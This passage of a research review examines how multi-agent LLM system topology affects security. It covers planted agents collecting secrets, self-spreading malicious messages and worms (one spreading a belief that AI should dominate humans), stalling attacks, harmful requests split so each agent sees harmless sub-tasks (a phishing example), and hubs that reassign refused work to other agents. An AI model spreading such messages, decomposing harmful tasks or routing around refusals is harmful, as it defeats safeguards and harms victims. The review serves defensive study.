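| 2 hops | 11.9 | 14.1 | 15.4 | 12.8 | 14.7 | – |
| 3 hops | 4.9 | 5.8 | 6.1 | – | – | – |
| 4 hops | 2.9 | 4.7 | – | – | – | – |
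| 5 hops | 1.3 | – | – | – | – | – |

Leakage roughly halves with each hop between the planted agent and its target, and at any given distance it barely differs between graphs. A planted agent next to the target in a chain collects about as much as one in a complete graph. The chain leaks less on average because it has more pairs of agents that are far apart. Gaps of a few points mean little, since the three placements tested in the complete graph are equivalent but their results ranged from 22.4% to 27.6%.

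A central position matters mainly because it shortens the distance to other agents. In the star, a planted agent at the hub collected 26.0% from an outer agent, while one in an outer position collected 12.8% from another outer agent. When the hub held the secret, a planted outer agent collected 30.8%.

These results also show how misleading the assumption of independent channels can be. In a complete graph of six, a secret can reach the planted agent directly or in two hops through any of the four other agents. If the direct route leaked 25% of the time and each of the four others independently leaked 12% of the time, the total would be

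1 − 0.75 × 0.88⁴ ≈ 55%.

The observed rate was 25%, no higher than for neighbours in a chain. This is probably because each agent in this experiment writes one response per round, which all its neighbours read. If the target leaves the secret out of that response, none of the five channels carries it. The extra channels would probably matter more in a system where the target writes a separate message to each neighbour, since each message would be another chance to leak the secret.

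The effect of distance varies with the model. In the six-agent chain, GPT-4o leaked 5.5% to direct neighbours and 0.6% to everyone else, while DeepSeek-V3.1 leaked 14% to neighbours and 6% to an agent five hops away. All four models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may leak fewer private details.

Most of the leakage happened in the first two or three rounds, so keeping discussions short offers little protection. In *NetSafe*, by contrast, the differences between graphs took many rounds to appear. Leakage also varied by type of data. Dates and places leaked most, while official identity numbers hardly leaked in any graph.

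### Leaks that need no attacker

An agent can also pass private data to another agent that shouldn't have it, because the task seems to require it. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) studied this in 485 scenarios from business, finance, healthcare and law. Each scenario began with two agents and rules about which private items they could share. Ogundoyin and Ikram then reran each scenario with more agents in different graphs, without giving the added agents permission to see the private items.

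The share of scenarios with at least one unauthorised disclosure of any kind varied little across topologies, from 60.6% to 62.8%. But the share in which private data reached one of the added agents varied a lot. With seven agents and no attacker, it was 35% in the star, 44% in the complete graph and 50% in a two-level hierarchy with a root, two sub-coordinators and four workers. With only the original two agents, it was zero by definition.

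*Topology Matters* recommends sparse or hierarchical graphs, yet the hierarchy did worst here. This may be because the two studies measure leaks differently. *Topology Matters* counts what a single planted agent collects, and a hierarchy can keep that agent far from the data. Ogundoyin and Ikram count a scenario if the data reaches any added agent, and in a hierarchy the coordinators who relay the work may themselves be unauthorised. The number of agents made almost no difference. In complete graphs of four, seven and ten agents, the rate stayed between 44% and 46%.

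However, the ranking of the graphs changed with the model and the framework, so it does not hold in general. Switching frameworks while keeping the same graph changed the leakage rate by a factor of about 150. The way a framework builds its messages and shared memory can therefore matter more than the choice of graph.

*PRISM* (2026), a study of secrets in agent pipelines, applies the same calculation to such leaks. If each of five later agents has a 5% chance of repeating a secret, the chance that at least one does is 23%. The calculation describes pipelines where every agent adds to a shared record that all later agents read. The last agent sees the secret as directly as the second, so distance along the chain gives no protection, and a longer chain only adds agents that could leak it.

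Ogundoyin and Ikram's remedy, RECONS, checks the recipient instead of the graph. Before a private item is sent, RECONS looks up whether the recipient may have it and disguises the item if not. This lowered the rate of unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.3% in their defence test. Blacking out every private item lowered the rate to 28.3%, but kept only 20.5% of the permitted disclosures, compared with 94.1% for RECONS. More than 95% of the leaks RECONS let through were items its detector failed to recognise as private.

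### Messages that agents copy onward

A self-copying message combines the two problems because it needs only one path to each new agent, and every agent it takes over opens more paths. The idea dates from 2024. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), Prompt Infection showed that a compromised agent could copy a malicious instruction to the agents connected to it, and Agent Smith did something similar with images stored in agents' memories. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) points out that the early text-based work covered particular applications and hand-built attacks, and did not test whether the messages persisted across sessions.

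Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested newer models and included that kind of survival. In their first experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one tried to convert the others to a belief and get them to spread it. In one graph, this agent could write to all five others. In the second, it could write to only one, which could write to the rest. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the idea that AI should dominate humans.

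Adoption was low in the second graph, mainly because the message did not get past the agent in the middle. This supports the idea that distance protects agents, but the comparison is biased in the second graph's favour because Papadopoulos and colleagues had selected the messages for how well they spread in the first graph, where a message can succeed without any agent passing it on. The message still spread in some runs of the second graph.

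The model mattered at least as much. The belief in AI dominance spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless beliefs spread more widely.

Their second experiment follows a message from one agent to the next over up to ten hops. The agents meet in pairs, and each loses its conversation history between meetings, so the message persists only if it is stored in the agent's files. For messages that asked agents to perform an action, the first carrier infected 61% of the agents it met. Later carriers infected about half, a rate that stayed roughly constant after the second hop.

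Whether a message spreads at these rates depends on how many agents each carrier can reach. At 50% per meeting, a carrier must meet more than two new agents for the number of carriers to grow, as with the epidemic threshold. In a one-way chain, each agent has one successor, so the message has a 0.5⁵ ≈ 3% chance of crossing five hops. In a complete graph of six agents, the first carrier can reach all five others, and at 61% each it would infect at least one about 99% of the time. Both figures assume that meetings are independent, and the experiment did not test either directly on a graph.

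Some messages kept spreading as well as before, but the beliefs they carried also faded as agents reworded them. For example, a message about AI rights turned into a general custom of treating the next agent as real. Counting infected agents can therefore overstate how much of the attacker's aim survives a long path.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions gave nearly complete protection, even when the researchers tried to develop messages that could overcome it. Agents with work to do were also harder to infect than idle ones, often because an infected agent focused on its task and didn't pass the message on. In a simulated social network, the same methods did not produce a message that spread well, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that any message had spread very successfully on Moltbook, a real social network for agents.

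Attacks that spread through files can reach many more agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied groups of 30 agents that read one another's shared documents, starting with three infected files. The attack reached 90% to 100% of the agents running GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 77% to 97% of those running Kimi-K2.6 and 60% to 80% of those running GPT-5.6 Luna. These ranges come from only three groups per model.

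Most of the spread in these groups went through a few agents and files. This resembles the risk from hubs, but a hub here is an agent whose files many others read, which a diagram of who may message whom wouldn't show. A chain of agents that all use the same folder could behave like a complete graph.

*AgentWorm* (2026), which also tests self-copying attacks, predicts that they would spread more slowly in practice than in its isolated setting, because ordinary traffic competes for an agent's attention and people may notice strange requests. This fits the failure in the simulated social network, but none of these experiments measures the size of the difference.

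### Messages that stall the system

Some messages disable agents rather than recruiting them for another purpose. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested one that keeps each agent producing useless responses and passing the message to its neighbours. They started the attack at a random agent in systems built with existing frameworks, and compared the message with a simpler one that asks agents to repeat an action. The table averages the results over four models, all from 2024 or earlier except Gemini 2.0 Flash.

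| Graph | Agents blocked by CORBA (%) | Turns until the peak | Agents blocked by the simpler message (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 95.0 | 4.0 | 74.6 |
| Ring | 90.8 | 4.9 | 52.1 |
| Chain | 82.9 | 6.0 | 44.2 |
| Tree | 79.6 | 5.8 | 45.0 |
| Random graph | 71.7 | 6.1 | 42.1 |

The star did worst against both messages and failed fastest. Every outer agent is one hop from the hub, so a message that takes over the hub can reach everyone in the next step. The chain slowed the attack but didn't contain it. Its channels must have run both ways, because in a one-way chain of six agents, an attack that starts at a random agent can reach only 58% of them on average, including the one where it starts.

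The percentages are consistent with six agents and ten trials per model, so each graph's average would come from about 40 runs. That is enough to make the star's high rate believable, but the ranking of the chain and the tree could be due to chance. With GPT-4, CORBA blocked 57% of the agents in the tree and 78% in the chain, but with Gemini 2.0 Flash it blocked slightly more in the tree than in the chain.

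This table has no complete graph, but Zhou and colleagues separately tested groups in which every agent read everything. The attack peaked within two turns and blocked an average of 72% of the agents in groups of five and 61% in groups of ten. Complete communication made the attack faster but didn't lead to the largest share of blocked agents, contrary to what a simple infection model would predict. The comparison with the star is rough because the group sizes differed from those in the table.

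A system can also stall when two agents keep handing the same task back and forth. In *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), hostile websites led a researcher agent and a shopping agent in CrewAI to do this, and the run crashed. A one-way chain prevents such loops between agents, while a ring or any two-way channel allows them. Even in a chain, though, a single agent can retry a failing tool forever. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of endless loops in agent software, lists timeouts and caps on repetitions and retries among the safeguards that may be missing or ineffective. These limits would stop a loop in any of the graphs, but not a command that needs to run only once.

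## Experiments with harmful requests split among agents

In the attacks described so far, someone lied to the agents or inserted hostile text into what they read. When a user instead asks honest agents for something harmful, the outcome depends on whether any agent refuses and whether that refusal stops the work.

Extra channels could therefore help here, even though they expose more agents to an injected command, because each additional agent that reads the whole request might refuse it.

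In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag and colleagues adapted three collections of single-agent tasks for teams: 100 harmful browser tasks (such as phishing and fraud), 160 requests to write malware, and 44 harmful tasks on a simulated desktop. The main model was GPT-4o. None of the agents' prompts mentioned safety, so any refusal came from the model's own training.

Four specialists did the work in each graph. In the browser tasks, one could only click, one filled in forms, one scrolled and one opened pages. The coding team had a designer, a coder, a reviewer and a tester. In the chain they worked in a fixed order, and in the complete graph any specialist could hand work to any other. The star added a fifth agent, a hub that gave the specialists their instructions.

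### Which differences are solid

The table gives the results in per cent. The brackets contain 95% Wilson intervals, a standard kind of confidence interval for proportions, calculated here from the case counts. The last column gives the success rate on separate sets of harmless tasks.

| Tasks | System | Refused at planning | Refused at execution | Partial harm | Completed harm | Harmless tasks done |
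|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Single agent | 75.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 (5.5–17.4) | 92.9 |
| Browser | Star | 45.0 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 31.0 (22.8–40.6) | 97.6 |
| Browser | Chain | 53.0 | 6.0 | 25.0 | 16.0 (10.1–24.4) | 95.2 |
| Browser | Complete graph | 78.0 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 7.0 (3.4–13.7) | 81.0 |
| Code | Single agent | 84.4 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 9.4 (5.8–14.9) | 58.0 |
| Code | Star | 25.6 | 31.9 | 25.0 | 17.5 (12.4–24.1) | 48.0 |
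| Code | Chain | 8.1 | 26.2 | 23.1 | 42.5 (35.1–50.2) | 56.0 |
| Code | Complete graph | 33.1 | 26.9 | 19.4 | 20.6 (15.1–27.5) | 54.0 |
| Desktop | Single agent | 68.2 | 9.1 | 18.2 | 4.5 (1.3–15.1) | 2.0 |
| Desktop | Star | 63.6 | 20.5 | 6.8 | 9.1 (3.6–21.2) | 0.0 |
| Desktop | Chain | 65.9 | 11.4 | 6.8 | 15.9 (7.9–29.4) | 0.0 |
| Desktop | Complete graph | 70.5 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 13.6 (6.4–26.7) | 0.0 |

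The most dangerous graph changed with the kind of work. On the browser tasks, harm completion was 24 points higher in the star than in the complete graph (interval about 14 to 34 points). On the code tasks, it was 25 points higher in the chain than in the star (interval 15 to 35).

The table allows 18 comparisons between pairs of systems, and about one in twenty would look significant by chance. Five differences remain significant after correcting for this. On the browser tasks, the star did worse than the complete graph and the single agent. On the code tasks, the chain did worse than each of the other three systems. The 15-point gap between the star and the chain on the browser tasks is probably real too, but its interval runs from 3 to 27 points. The complete graph's apparent advantage over the single agent on those tasks is only three cases in a hundred.

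All the systems faced the same tasks, so a paired comparison would be more exact, but it might not change the result much. In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) later moved Qwen3-235B from a single agent to a star, and completed harm on the browser tasks rose from 17% to 36%. Their paired interval for the increase was 7 to 31 points, almost exactly what the unpaired formula gives.

The desktop results don't support a ranking of the graphs. The four rates represent 2, 4, 7 and 6 cases out of 44. If partial harm is also counted, the single agent and the chain tie at 10 cases each, and the star has the fewest with 7. GPT-4o also completed almost none of the harmless desktop tasks, so its low harm rate may be partly due to incompetence.

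The star also looks worse on the code tasks when partial harm is counted. It completed only 17.5% of the malware requests but took at least one harmful action in 42.5% of them, compared with 13.1% for the single agent.

Language models judged the outcomes, and the researchers corrected the errors they found. A final check of 10% of the remaining logs found discrepancies in 7% of those checked. Random errors at that rate could not easily produce a 24-point gap, but they make the smaller differences even less certain.

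### How a hub splits a request

One browser task asks for an email to a company manager that poses as a vendor's, mentions an invented meeting and requests sensitive project details. GPT-4o refused the task when working alone. In the star, the hub told the form-filling specialist to enter the address, then a subject line, then a short message asking for the details ahead of next week's meeting. It then told the clicking specialist to press "Send". Neither specialist refused, and the phishing email went out.

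The email is fraudulent because the sender is not a vendor and no meeting exists. The specialists had no way to know this, so each instruction looked harmless. Every time the hub calls a specialist, the software starts a new conversation that contains only the hub's instruction.

The hub, however, had the full request. It refused only 45 of the 100 browser requests, whereas the single agent refused 75 before acting. Compared with the single agent, the star had 21 more cases of completed harm, 8 more of partial harm and one more refusal by a specialist. The specialists therefore seldom made up for the hub's lower refusal rate.

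Specialists refused only 2 of the 55 browser requests that the hub let through, but 51 of the 119 code requests. The harmful purpose is probably easier to recognize in an instruction to write part of a program that floods a network address than in an instruction to click a button.

Hagag and colleagues suggest that the complete graph did well on the browser tasks because every agent was responsible for the whole task and could see the goal. That is plausible, but extra readers added little protection. If four agents each refused 75% of requests independently, at least one would refuse

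1 − 0.25⁴ ≈ 99.6%

of the time. The complete graph's actual refusal rate was 82%, counting both stages. Not every agent necessarily took part in every task, and copies of one model probably tend to refuse the same requests, just as they tend to make the same mistakes.

The code tasks fit this explanation less well. Agents in the complete graph refused only 33% of malware requests at the planning stage, compared with 84% for the single agent. If they could also see the goal in these tasks, something else made them more compliant, possibly their job descriptions, which told them to design, write, review or test code.

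### Tests of the splitting itself

These experiments change the graph, the prompts and what each agent sees at the same time. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of splitting tasks by removing the team. Their desktop tasks have harmless instructions but dangerous surroundings, such as a phishing email with instructions to run a script. They picked 43 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had consistently refused when working alone but not when working as the specialist in a team led by GPT-5.

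Claude then worked alone on all 43 tasks again. It caused harm in 27.9% of them when given the original instruction and in 79.1% when given the hub's list of sub-tasks instead. Selecting the tasks where the team had made the most difference exaggerates the effect, but it can't explain why two versions of the same task had such different results.

Claude did not recognize the danger even though it received the whole list of steps at once. When the researchers asked it to reconstruct the user's instruction from that list and then worked from its reconstruction, the rate was 86.1%. An agent can therefore see every step without recovering the information that would have made it refuse.

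The size of the sub-tasks also affected how often the hub refused. Ding and colleagues tested the same team on 80 tasks, and the hub refused 5 when each sub-task allowed at most two actions and 15 when it had to delegate everything in one sub-task. They think a single large instruction forces the hub to spell out the whole plan, which makes the risk easier to notice. A designer could enlarge the sub-tasks without changing the graph.

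Rewording a harmful request can have a similar effect even without splitting it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, rewrote openly harmful requests as routine office work. For example, a demand to print a secret payment key became a request to check that the credentials were in place. A single agent complied more often with the reworded version in three of the four model families tested, all except Claude. When a planning agent made the system safer, it did so mainly by refusing. Once the planner had written out steps, the agent assigned to carry them out often did so.

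That agent's prompt also said that the planner had approved the task. When the prompt instead told it to evaluate the task independently, compliance fell sharply in both models tested. An agent's assumptions about earlier checks may therefore matter as much as its place in the graph, although the exact rates depend on which model judged the answers.

### Why the coding chain complied

The coding chain refused 8.1% of malware requests at the planning stage, the lowest rate of any system in the study. Hagag and colleagues attribute this to its order of design, code, review and test, which is how software teams normally work. The designer turns a request for malware into an algorithm, a list of imports and a set of steps, so the coder receives what looks like an ordinary specification.

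The two later stages in the chain checked the code's quality but not whether it was harmful, so malware that works passes both. The reviewer was prompted to check whether the code matched the required signature, included every feature and handled edge cases. The tester was prompted to check whether it ran correctly.

This explains the later agents better than the first one, which must have received the harmful description itself. The low refusal rate at planning suggests that the first agent usually complied. This agent, the designer, had instructions to analyse function signatures and plan an implementation, so its role may have made the request seem routine. Testing a single agent with the designer's prompt could separate the effect of the role from that of the chain, but the study did not include such a test.

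The browser chain had no such familiar workflow, since its order of click, fill, scroll, navigate does not match any normal way of using a website. The configuration list calls its control "round-robin", so the agents may have taken repeated turns, as in a ring. The chain's 95.2% success rate on harmless tasks would also be surprising if each agent had acted only once. The difference between the two chains, 16% and 42.5%, therefore reflects different jobs and perhaps different patterns of communication.

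### Dividing roles without changing the graph

The abstract reports that attack success varied by a factor of up to 3.8. That figure compares 38% for a hub with two browser specialists to 10% for a single agent, so it measures the effect of dividing up the work, not of the choice of graph. The study also tested several other divisions under a hub. The next table gives completed harm as a percentage.

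| Division of work | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Hub and one executor, general plan | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Hub and one executor, detailed plan | 5.0 | 23.1 | 4.5 |
| Hub and one executor, one action at a time | 3.0 | 25.0 | 2.3 |
| Hub and two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Hub and three specialists | 27.0 | 23.8 | 6.8 |
| Hub and four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |

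On the browser tasks, completed harm ranged from 3% to 38% across different ways of dividing work under a hub, compared with 7% to 31% across the star, chain and complete graphs. On the code tasks, the graph mattered more than the division of work, with a range of 25 points between graphs and 11 points between ways of dividing work under a hub.

The lowest browser rate came from a hub that gave one executor a single action at a time, so small instructions alone don't make a star dangerous. That hub refused 82% of the requests at planning, compared with 45% for the hub with four specialists. The four-specialist hub's prompt told it to study the page and decide which specialist to call next, which may have made it focus on the next step instead of the goal. Hagag and colleagues do not test this explanation.

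### Useful work and shared memory

The complete graph's low rate of harm on the browser tasks seemed to come with a lower success rate on the harmless ones. It completed 34 of the 42 harmless browser tasks (81.0%), while the star completed 41 (97.6%). A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

The loss was specific to GPT-4o with private memory. With the five other models tested on the browser tasks, the complete graph did at least as well as the star on harmless tasks. The loss disappeared when all the GPT-4o agents could read the full record of one another's actions, observations and reasoning. The complete graph then also completed 97.6% of the harmless tasks, and its rate of completed harm was 8%.

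One might expect shared memory to make the star safer too, by letting each specialist see what the others were doing. The table gives GPT-4o's completed harm as a percentage. The study did not vary memory in the chain.

| Tasks | Graph | Private memory | Own past reasoning added | All memory shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Star | 31.0 | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| Browser | Complete graph | 7.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 |
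| Code | Star | 17.5 | 21.2 | 23.8 |
| Code | Complete graph | 20.6 | 19.4 | 15.0 |
| Desktop | Star | 9.1 | 13.6 | 9.1 |
| Desktop | Complete graph | 13.6 | 15.9 | 18.2 |

Sharing memory made no difference distinguishable from chance. The largest change from private to fully shared memory was in the coding star, where completed harm rose by 10 cases out of 160, or about 6 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −3 to +15 points. In the coding complete graph, which Hagag and colleagues single out as the one case where more memory consistently improved safety, the improvement was only 9 cases out of 160.

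The browser star is the most informative case because its specialists supposedly failed for lack of context, yet giving them the shared record did not lower the rate. Ding and colleagues similarly found that a full list of steps did not reveal the danger. A more direct test would give every specialist the user's original request.

A shared record could be much riskier when secrets or injected instructions are involved, but Hagag and colleagues tested neither injected messages nor planted agents. The complete graph's good browser result therefore applies only to attacks by a malicious user.

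### Models that refuse more

The choice of model affected the results more than the choice of graph. The next table shows completed harm on the browser tasks as a percentage, with 100 requests per entry.

| Model | Single agent | Star | Chain | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 31 | 16 | 7 |
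| Qwen3-VL | 9 | 37 | 21 | 20 |
| Llama 70B | 27 | 35 | 26 | 36 |

The star was clearly the worst graph for Qwen3-VL, as it was for GPT-4o. For Llama 70B, the star and the complete graph were nearly equal. The top three models completed so few harmful requests that the test can't rank their graphs. Even 0 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%.

Hagag and colleagues attribute the low rates to stronger safety training. In every graph, GPT-5.4 refused at least 93% of the browser requests during planning, so few harmful requests reached the stage where splitting could hide them. On the code tasks, it completed 2 out of 160 malware requests in the chain and none as a single agent, in the star or in the complete graph.

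It did less well on the desktop, where it completed 11.4% of the harmful tasks alone and between 6.8% and 11.4% in the three graphs. GPT-5.4 also completed 42% of the harmless desktop tasks alone, compared with 2% for GPT-4o. A more capable model may refuse more often and still do more damage because it is better at finishing the tasks it accepts.

Safety training also protects less when the request an agent receives does not look harmful. On the full set of 300 tasks used by Ding and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm at least once in three attempts on 73.0% of tasks when working alone, and on 92.7% in a team led by GPT-5. When it refused alone, it almost always did so at the first step. In the team, where it received only the hub's sub-tasks, it hardly ever refused.

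### Whether a refusal stops the work

*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* tested GPT-4o with different software and found that teams were often safer than a single agent. Its most useful comparison uses the LangGraph framework throughout and changes only whether a central agent directs the work. The figures are percentages of harmful tasks completed.

| Tasks | Single agent | LangGraph with a central agent | LangGraph without one |
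|---|---|---|---|
| Running harmful code | 62.5 | 52.8 | 24.5 |
| Harmful web tasks | 46.0 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| Harmful use of other tools | 57.3 | 19.0 | 27.6 |

Removing the central agent more than halved completed harm on the code tasks, made practically no difference on the web tasks and increased it on tasks with other tools. Here too, the ranking of the graphs depended on the type of task. The single agent had higher rates, but it also used different software, so working alone may not be the cause.

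The framework also determined what happened after a refusal. In Magentic-One, when the planner declined to write a plan for a harmful task, the system could still call the specialists, though they usually refused as well. In other runs, a specialist refused and the central agent gave the work to another specialist, which completed it. A central agent that treats a refusal as a failed step and looks for another way to finish the task can undo the protection its specialists provide.

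## Simulations of large populations of agents

Most of the experiments described so far used ten agents or fewer, because every message requires a call to a language model. Passaro and colleagues simulated up to 100,000 agents by replacing the calls with a table of probabilities. They measured how many stubborn agents it takes to change a word that everyone else already uses, and how that number depends on the network and the stubborn agents' positions in it.

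### The naming game

The naming game models how a group comes to share a word without a leader. Two agents meet and each picks a word. Both gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they don't, and then they meet other agents. No agent sees the whole population or earns anything for general agreement. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, describes a 2015 experiment in which people played a version of the game by naming a face. One name took over when anyone could meet anyone, while local names could survive in sparser networks.

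In Passaro and colleagues' version, agents choose between two words, such as "tall" and "short", and remember their last five meetings. Each remembered meeting consists of the agent's own word and its partner's, which makes four combinations, so the number of possible memories is

1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) described each of these memories to a model and recorded how likely it was to pick each word. The resulting table, called a policy, can replace the model in simulations. One round in a population of 100,000 consists of 100,000 meetings and would need 200,000 model calls. With a policy, the computer replaces each call by looking up a probability and drawing a random number. Populations simulated this way behave much like populations of live models.

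The policies come from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, each with eleven word pairs from a test of social stereotypes. Passaro and colleagues placed these policies on four networks, shown here for 10,000 agents.

| Network | Who can meet whom | Mean number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Anyone can meet anyone | 9,999 |
| Strong hubs | Half the agents have 4 or 5 neighbours, a few have up to 100 | 8.64 |
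| Weak hubs | 84% of agents have 4 or 5 neighbours, very few have many more | 4.76 |
| Regular | Every agent has 4 neighbours, assigned at random | 4 |

### How many stubborn agents it takes

A committed minority is a group of agents that always use the same word, whatever they hear. In these tests, all the other agents start with memories full of agreement on the opposite word. The critical fraction is the smallest share of committed agents that converts the population in at least half of the runs. The table gives the median critical fraction over all models, word pairs and directions of change, with the number of agents out of 10,000 in brackets.

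| Position of the minority | Strong hubs | Weak hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% (260) | 6.4% (640) |
| Random | 16.0% (1,600) | 12.8% (1,280) |
| Least connected agents | 34.9% (3,490) | 15.4% (1,540) |

In the strong-hub network, an attacker who controls the hubs needs about a sixth as many agents as one who places agents at random. The three positions ranked in the same order in every condition, apart from some ties.

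The differences nearly vanish if one counts meetings instead of agents. In the main version of the simulation, each meeting takes place on a randomly chosen link, so an agent with ten times as many neighbours has ten times as many meetings. The best-connected 2.5% of agents in the strong-hub network have 54.8 neighbours on average, and their share of all places in meetings is

0.025 × 54.8 / 8.64 ≈ 16%.

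Agents placed at random need to make up 16% of the population, so they take up about 16% of the places. For the least connected agents, the share implied by the network's distribution of neighbours is about 17%. In the weak-hub network, the share is about 13% for all three positions. A hub's advantage in this game thus seems to come mainly from how often it speaks. The shares match less closely for individual word pairs. When QwQ agents had to switch between "wife" and "husband" in the easier direction, the shares were roughly 29% for hubs, 22% for randomly placed agents and 19% for the least connected agents.

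By the same count, the hub of a six-agent star has half of the places in meetings and each outer agent has a tenth. This fits the finding from small-group discussions that a liar at the hub does the most damage.

The results vary enormously around the medians, depending on the words. When QwQ agents used the words "gay" and "straight" and the committed minority sat at the hubs of the strong-hub network, about 10 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to change the convention in one direction, but about 9,770 were needed in the other. For two of Llama's word pairs, one of the two conventions collapsed without any committed agents. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) had already found critical fractions from 2% to 67%, depending on the model, in populations where any agent can meet any other. For comparison, *Group interactions modulate critical mass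 dynamics in social convention* (2021) cites 25% from experiments with people and 10% to 40% from theoretical versions of the naming game.

### Does full connection protect a population?

Passaro and colleagues expected that, with committed agents placed at random, the regular network would be the easiest to convert, followed by networks with weak hubs, those with strong hubs and the fully connected population. The table gives the median critical fraction as a percentage. The "preferred" word is the one that usually wins when a fully connected population starts from scratch.

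| Model | Word to be overturned | Regular | Weak hubs | Strong hubs | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Preferred | 12.2 | 13.4 | 15.4 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | Other | 5.1 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| Phi-4 | Preferred | 12.8 | 14.7 | 21.1 | 28.8 |
| Phi-4 | Other | 10.2 | 12.2 | 18.6 | 26.2 |
| QwQ-32B | Preferred | 42.2 | 37.8 | 37.1 | 43.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Other | 7.0 | 8.3 | 14.1 | 23.0 |
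| Llama 3.1 70B | Preferred | 30.7 | 28.2 | 25.6 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Other | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Statistical tests supported the expected order in five of the eight combinations of model and word: both words for GPT-4o and Phi-4, and the less preferred word for QwQ. With Phi-4, overturning the preferred word took 1,280 of 10,000 agents in the regular network and 2,880 in the fully connected population. QwQ's preferred word showed no trend. For Llama, the order was reversed for the preferred word, and the network made no significant difference for the other word.

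Chance clusters of committed agents may explain the usual order. If 16% of agents are committed and each agent has four neighbours, about 12% of agents have at least two committed neighbours. At least half of what these agents hear supports the new word, and once they adopt it they can pass it on. In the fully connected population, everyone meets a committed agent about 16% of the time, so no agent faces that much pressure for long. This is the redundancy effect again, with many honest contacts diluting the influence of the committed ones. Chance clusters don't explain the result for Llama, whose agents evidently respond to their memories differently.

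Density also affects how quickly a population agrees when it starts without a convention and no agent is committed to one. With GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ, the fully connected population was fastest and the regular network slowest. QwQ agents with four neighbours took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as fully connected ones, depending on the words. With 16 neighbours they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 at most 1.05 times. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first dozen or so extra links per agent.

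Llama was again the exception, and some of its word pairs settled faster in sparse networks. With "young" and "old", large fully connected populations never agreed, but regular networks always did. Reshuffling the links before every meeting removed this benefit, so the benefit depended on agents meeting the same neighbours repeatedly. The network rarely affected which word won. Among the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, only two had different winners in different networks, both with GPT-4o.

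### Live models on small networks

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran the naming game with Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on eight networks of 16 agents each. The agents chose from ten letters and remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 meetings. Four of the networks were "centralised", meaning that a few agents bridged tight clusters. None resembled a star, because every agent had exactly three neighbours.

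The clustered networks ended up with more rival letters still in use. Agents there agreed with their own cluster, while other clusters settled on other letters. Longer memories had opposite effects on speed in the two groups:

| Meetings remembered | Rounds to settle, clustered networks | Rounds to settle, other networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 926 | 419 |
| 10 | 190 | 615 |

"Settling" here means that the number of letters in use stops changing, even if several remain. Passaro and colleagues fixed memory at five meetings throughout, so some of their results on speed might differ with a longer or shorter memory.

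Bridging agents matched their partners less often than other agents in the same network, probably because the groups they connected used different letters. Such agents might be easy for an attacker to sway, but Mehdizadeh and Hilbert included no committed agents in their runs, so they could not test this.

*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) started with a minority of 20% of the agents, placed at random in ten networks. These agents could change their opinions. When the minority held "Yes" and the majority "No", the majority won every simulation in every network. The network made a difference only when the minority's opinion was persuasive to the model. A fully connected network then helped the minority survive, while a lattice helped eliminate it.

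### A study that finds no effect of topology

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Passaro and colleagues. Dhayalkar had eight small models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, estimate how likely a claim was to be true before and after reading another agent's estimate. From 73,080 such measurements, Dhayalkar fitted a rule for how each model revised its estimates, then used these rules to simulate populations of 10,000 agents for 30 rounds on 27 graphs. The graph's density and connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the populations' final average belief. With four of the eight models, the simulated agents drifted into believing false claims on every kind of graph.

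Results with live agents were similar. Each group had twelve agents connected in a complete, ring, star or small-world graph (a ring with some links rewired at random). Changing the graph moved the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

The individual exchanges also cast doubt on the averaging rule used in theoretical work on stubborn agents. When the two estimates were far apart, agents moved away from the other agent's estimate in 5% to 24% of cases, depending on the model. Part of this is probably drift, since the models also changed their estimates when nobody sent them a message. But the agents often ended up outside the range of opinions they had heard, which can never happen to an agent that averages.

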